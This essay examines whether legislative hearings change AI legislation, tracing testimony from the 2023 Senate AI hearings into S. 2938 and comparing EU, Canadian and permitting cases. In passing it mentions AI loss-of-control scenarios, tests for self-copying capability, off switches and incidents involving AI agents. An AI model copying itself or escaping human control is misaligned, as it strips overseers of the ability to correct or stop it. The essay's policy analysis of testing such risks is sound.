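South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law about three months after a committee took testimony on AI, but Canada's AI bill died after its committee had heard dozens of witnesses. Whether a bill passes is therefore a crude measure of a hearing's effect. A hearing could affect the law in four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

Testimony can give members information that leads them to change a bill's text. Readers can look for this influence by checking changes made after the hearing against the transcript. A hearing can also put pressure on a company or agency, whether or not a bill advances. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI told Australian legislators how many organisations it had notified of incidents involving its agents.

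The other two effects involve people outside the room. By holding a hearing, a chair can signal that a bill will move, which leads members and lobbyists to start bargaining over it. The hearing also leaves a transcript that people can use later. American courts sometimes consult these transcripts when a law is unclear, though they usually give more weight to the report in which a committee explains its bill. S. 2938 has neither, so if it became law as written, a judge deciding whether its "loss-of-control" definition covers an ordinary software error would have no hearing transcript to consult.

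### Whether testimony helps a bill pass

In *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress* (2014), Burstein followed a random sample of policy proposals from the Congress of 1989–1990 through the legislative process. Most hearing datasets leave out proposals that never got a hearing, but his sample could include them. He found that the publicly reported efforts of interest groups had "virtually no impact" on whether policy changed. In a chapter called *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014), he considered whether testimony might be an exception, because legislators ask for it themselves and can question the people who give it. He and C. Elizabeth Hirsh had examined the same question in a 2007 article.

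Testimony is harder to study this way than advocacy in general, because a proposal has testimony only if a chair scheduled a hearing. Researchers can compare the arguments that witnesses made for successful and unsuccessful proposals, but they can't see what would have happened to the same proposals without a hearing.

Outside support also complicates the comparison. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied the interest groups that members named as supporters in "Dear Colleague" letters, which members send one another to promote their bills. Endorsements from well-connected groups helped a bill gain cosponsors early on. Later, bills with more endorsing groups and more cosponsors were more likely to pass. Chairs may also favour these bills when they schedule hearings, a selection problem that affects most studies of hearings. The letters also give busy members a quick cue about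 a bill, so a hearing adds less information.

Only 6% of 862 state legislators surveyed in 2012 said that testimony changes their votes, according to WashU's *Legislative decision-making can be influenced by testimony*. Most said that it made them more aware of an issue or led them to do something about it, such as further research. The 6% could be too low, because politicians may not like to admit that a witness changed their minds. But if testimony mostly prompts members to look into a subject, its effect would show up in the wording of bills and amendments before it did in votes.

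### One bill and 112 speeches

Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, tried to measure that effect on wording. They compared the versions of a 2017 House bill on storing nuclear waste from before and after a hearing. Software found the differences, and a language model grouped them into nine changes. The model then picked out the speeches relevant to each change and scored them from 0 to 3 on how early the speaker raised the idea, how much the speaker added, and how closely the speech matched the new text.

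The hearing had 112 speeches, which made 1,008 pairs of a speech and a change. The model judged 96 of them relevant. Only 14 scored high on all three points, and the bill adopted a speaker's words almost verbatim in only one of those. That provision made clear that temporary storage would not release the government from its duty to dispose of the waste. More often, the match was in how the speaker had described the problem. Bosley and colleagues conclude that the hearing informed the committee and was not just a place to take positions.

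The study is presented as a trial of the method, with scores that others still need to validate. Some of the data is unreliable. One influential witness appears in one table as a think-tank analyst and in another as a representative of a power company. The list of influential speakers also includes people labelled as members of Congress, although the method is meant to measure outside witnesses.

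A bigger problem is that the hearing took place on September 26, 2017, after the Energy and Commerce Committee had approved its amended version of the bill by 49 votes to 4 on June 28. Bosley and colleagues used the version that the committee formally reported in November, but it carried the amendments that members had approved in June. The witnesses were therefore probably discussing ideas that were already in the bill, and some may have read it. Anyone using this method on an AI bill should start from the date of the committee's vote.

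### From the 2023 hearings to S. 2938

The Judiciary subcommittee's AI hearings can be traced over a longer period. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley heard witnesses in May and July 2023, published their Bipartisan Framework that September, and introduced S. 2938 two years later. The framework had five parts: a licensing body, legal liability, limits on exports to adversaries, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Crowell's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes each part. The table tracks seven proposals from the first two hearings.

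| Proposal and witness | Framework, September 2023 | S. 2938, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An agency to license the most capable models (Altman) | Yes, an independent oversight body | No, but the Energy Secretary's plan for permanent oversight would cover licensing |
| A safety review before wide release (Marcus) | Through the licence | Testing before release, with no requirement to pass |
| Independent audits (Altman, Amodei) | The oversight body could audit companies seeking a licence | Government tests, with outside assessment where feasible |
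| Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as self-copying (Altman) | Risk assessment in general terms | Tests that include loss-of-control scenarios |
| Rules for particular uses, not for models (Montgomery) | In part, with licences and human review for high-risk uses | No, coverage depends on training compute |
| A compulsory off switch (Russell) | "Safety brakes", including human review of AI decisions | No |
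| Money for testing research at NIST (Amodei) | Not among the five parts | No, the programme would be in the Energy Department |

The senators kept more of the ideas about testing than of the others, and made them more specific. They kept licensing only as a subject for a later plan. They dropped the framework's right for individuals to sue AI companies, but Hawley returned to liability in a separate bill in 2026.

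The match between testimony and text is still weak evidence that the witnesses shaped the text. The senators also met companies and experts in private, and companies were publishing the same ideas elsewhere. In May 2023, months before its president testified, Microsoft published a policy paper asking for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure. Politics can also explain why licensing faded. By 2025 the White House opposed new restrictions on AI, and Altman had told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

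The third hearing came too late to shape the framework, which the senators had published four days earlier, but Blumenthal promised the witnesses that their insights would "enrich and expand" it. Woodrow Hartzog, the law professor who warned against stopping at audits, wanted lawmakers to ask first whether some AI systems should exist at all. Two years later the two senators introduced a bill consisting mostly of assessments. The provision closest to Hartzog's question requires the testing programme to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence.

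Comparing texts can also miss less direct influence. A company that persuades senators to think of AI risk as a testing problem has influenced the bill, even if none of its phrases appear there. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines industry influence in all six of the subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, which had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It sorts transcript passages of about three lines into recurring themes. But the transcripts can't show whether a senator got an idea from a witness or already had it.

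Hawley's hearing in September 2026 gives researchers a cleaner test of whether testimony changes legislation. Marius Hobbhahn asked senators for evaluations during internal use, a year after the sponsors had written S. 2938 to ban only untested releases. If they reintroduce the bill in 2027 with a ban on untested internal use, researchers can compare the versions from before and after his testimony. Even then, they couldn't attribute the change to his testimony alone, because the Hugging Face break-in also showed the need for testing during internal use.

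### Two provisions abroad

Witnesses at the European Parliament's hearing in March 2022 could have urged members to regulate general-purpose models, but they had no wording on such models to examine. In June 2023 the Parliament added a requirement to involve independent experts in testing. The negotiators of the final text kept the duty to evaluate the most powerful models but let developers do it themselves, though the European Commission can appoint independent experts to check a model. In July 2025 a voluntary code of practice restored the requirement for outside evaluators, with exceptions, for developers that sign it to show that they comply with the law.

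The closed negotiations therefore mattered more to this provision than the hearing did. A hearing in the autumn of 2023 might have brought out the main practical question, whether enough qualified outside evaluators existed. The code's drafters had to deal with that question later and included an exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

The Canadian government proposed an amendment requiring developers of general-purpose systems to assess foreseeable harms and test their safeguards. Appearing as the committee's first witness, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced that he would amend the bill, so the later witnesses didn't persuade him to do it. Opposition members objected at the hearings that witnesses couldn't see the amendment's wording, which helped make it public.

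The committee never reached the AI part of the bill, so members did not vote on the amendment. The public learned more about the government's plans from the hearings, but the hearings had no effect on the law.

### Eighteen hearings on permitting

The House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Brett Guthrie, held no reported hearing on the FRONTIER Act in 2026. It gave far more time to permitting reform, which aims to speed up government approval of pipelines, power lines and factories. In the committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Floor Remarks on Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026), Guthrie counted 18 hearings and 81 expert witnesses on the subject over the two-year Congress. His count may include hearings that were only partly about permitting.

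The House nevertheless passed the Senate's version of the bill on December 1. Guthrie said he had raised concerns about provisions that would give the federal government a larger role in planning electricity transmission, including who pays for new lines and when the government can take land for them. He had tried to soften them and accepted the rest to get a bipartisan bill. He called the result "not perfect" in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026).

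A House committee can't make the Senate use its hearing record, however long it is. The Senate's negotiators have reason to write whatever text can get 60 votes. Guthrie also described the record as identifying the biggest challenges facing industry, which is different from testing a particular solution. The hearings may have helped convince members that Congress should act, and Guthrie supported much of what the Senate wrote. Measuring how much of the committee's work survived would require comparing its proposals with the Senate's text, clause by clause.

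The comparison with AI is uneven because permitting already had the support of party leaders and large industries. Both subjects were before the same chair in the same Congress, so the difference in hearings is good evidence of his priorities, but much weaker evidence of what 18 hearings on AI testing would have achieved.

### Theatre and private bargaining

There is good evidence for part of the common complaint that hearings are theatre. Ju Yeon Park scored how strongly House members used their statements in hearings to send political messages, or grandstand. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), she argued that members do this more when they have little power over legislation. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), she used hearing transcripts from 1997 to 2016 and found that members who grandstanded more tended to win a larger share of the vote at the next election.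 This suggests that a member can gain from a hearing even if the committee learns nothing from it.

However, Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how a policy is working. Most sessions on AI risk since 2023 have been about problems, so their tone is a poor guide to how senators would behave at a hearing on the text of a testing bill.

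The choice of witnesses also matters. *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) compares the arguments of members and witnesses in hearings on abortion and on genetically modified food. In the abortion hearings, Republicans' arguments were closer to those of the witnesses when their party held the majority and so invited most of the witnesses. The food hearings showed no such pattern. The debate over AI testing currently looks more like the one over food, since testing has supporters and critics in both parties, but a hearing dominated by preemption could look more like the abortion hearings. In their work on witnesses, Ban and colleagues found that testimony contained less analysis as committees became more polarised, and more analysis when more members attended and spoke.

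A televised hearing might still put pressure on companies by changing public opinion, but a whistleblower's account of an AI laboratory is unlikely to persuade people just because she gave it under oath. In *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, Nyhan (2010) ran many experiments, including several national surveys, in which he told some people that a claim came from testimony in Congress or in court. The label rarely made a significant difference. A hearing may, however, bring the whistleblower a larger audience, an effect these experiments did not test.

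The case for private negotiation, where senators can trade concessions more freely, is stronger than the complaint that hearings are theatre. Outside groups also get results in private. *Before the Roll Call*, a study of interest groups' success on dozens of provisions in two complex bills, found that groups that lobbied committee staff got what they wanted more often. Groups did worse when they opposed one another, and they didn't always win even when the public could see almost none of the process. The link between lobbying staff and success is also a reason for outsiders to want hearings, because a small organisation that tests models may have no regular contact with committee staff.

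Private talks are not always faster than hearings. The Senate's AI negotiations had not produced an agreement after two months, and a chair could have held a hearing in that time while the negotiators continued to meet. The main drawback would have been political, since senators may find it harder to abandon a position in private after defending it in public.

Supporters of hearings reply that bill text tends to cause problems later if nobody has examined it in public. The evidence is mostly individual cases, and some of them weaken the argument. The Senate's 2015 bill on human trafficking had a hearing, for example, but Democrats still overlooked its abortion restriction.

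The confusion over whether S. 2938 requires government approval before release is a better example. If a witness had asked the sponsors about it, they could have amended the bill to clarify it.
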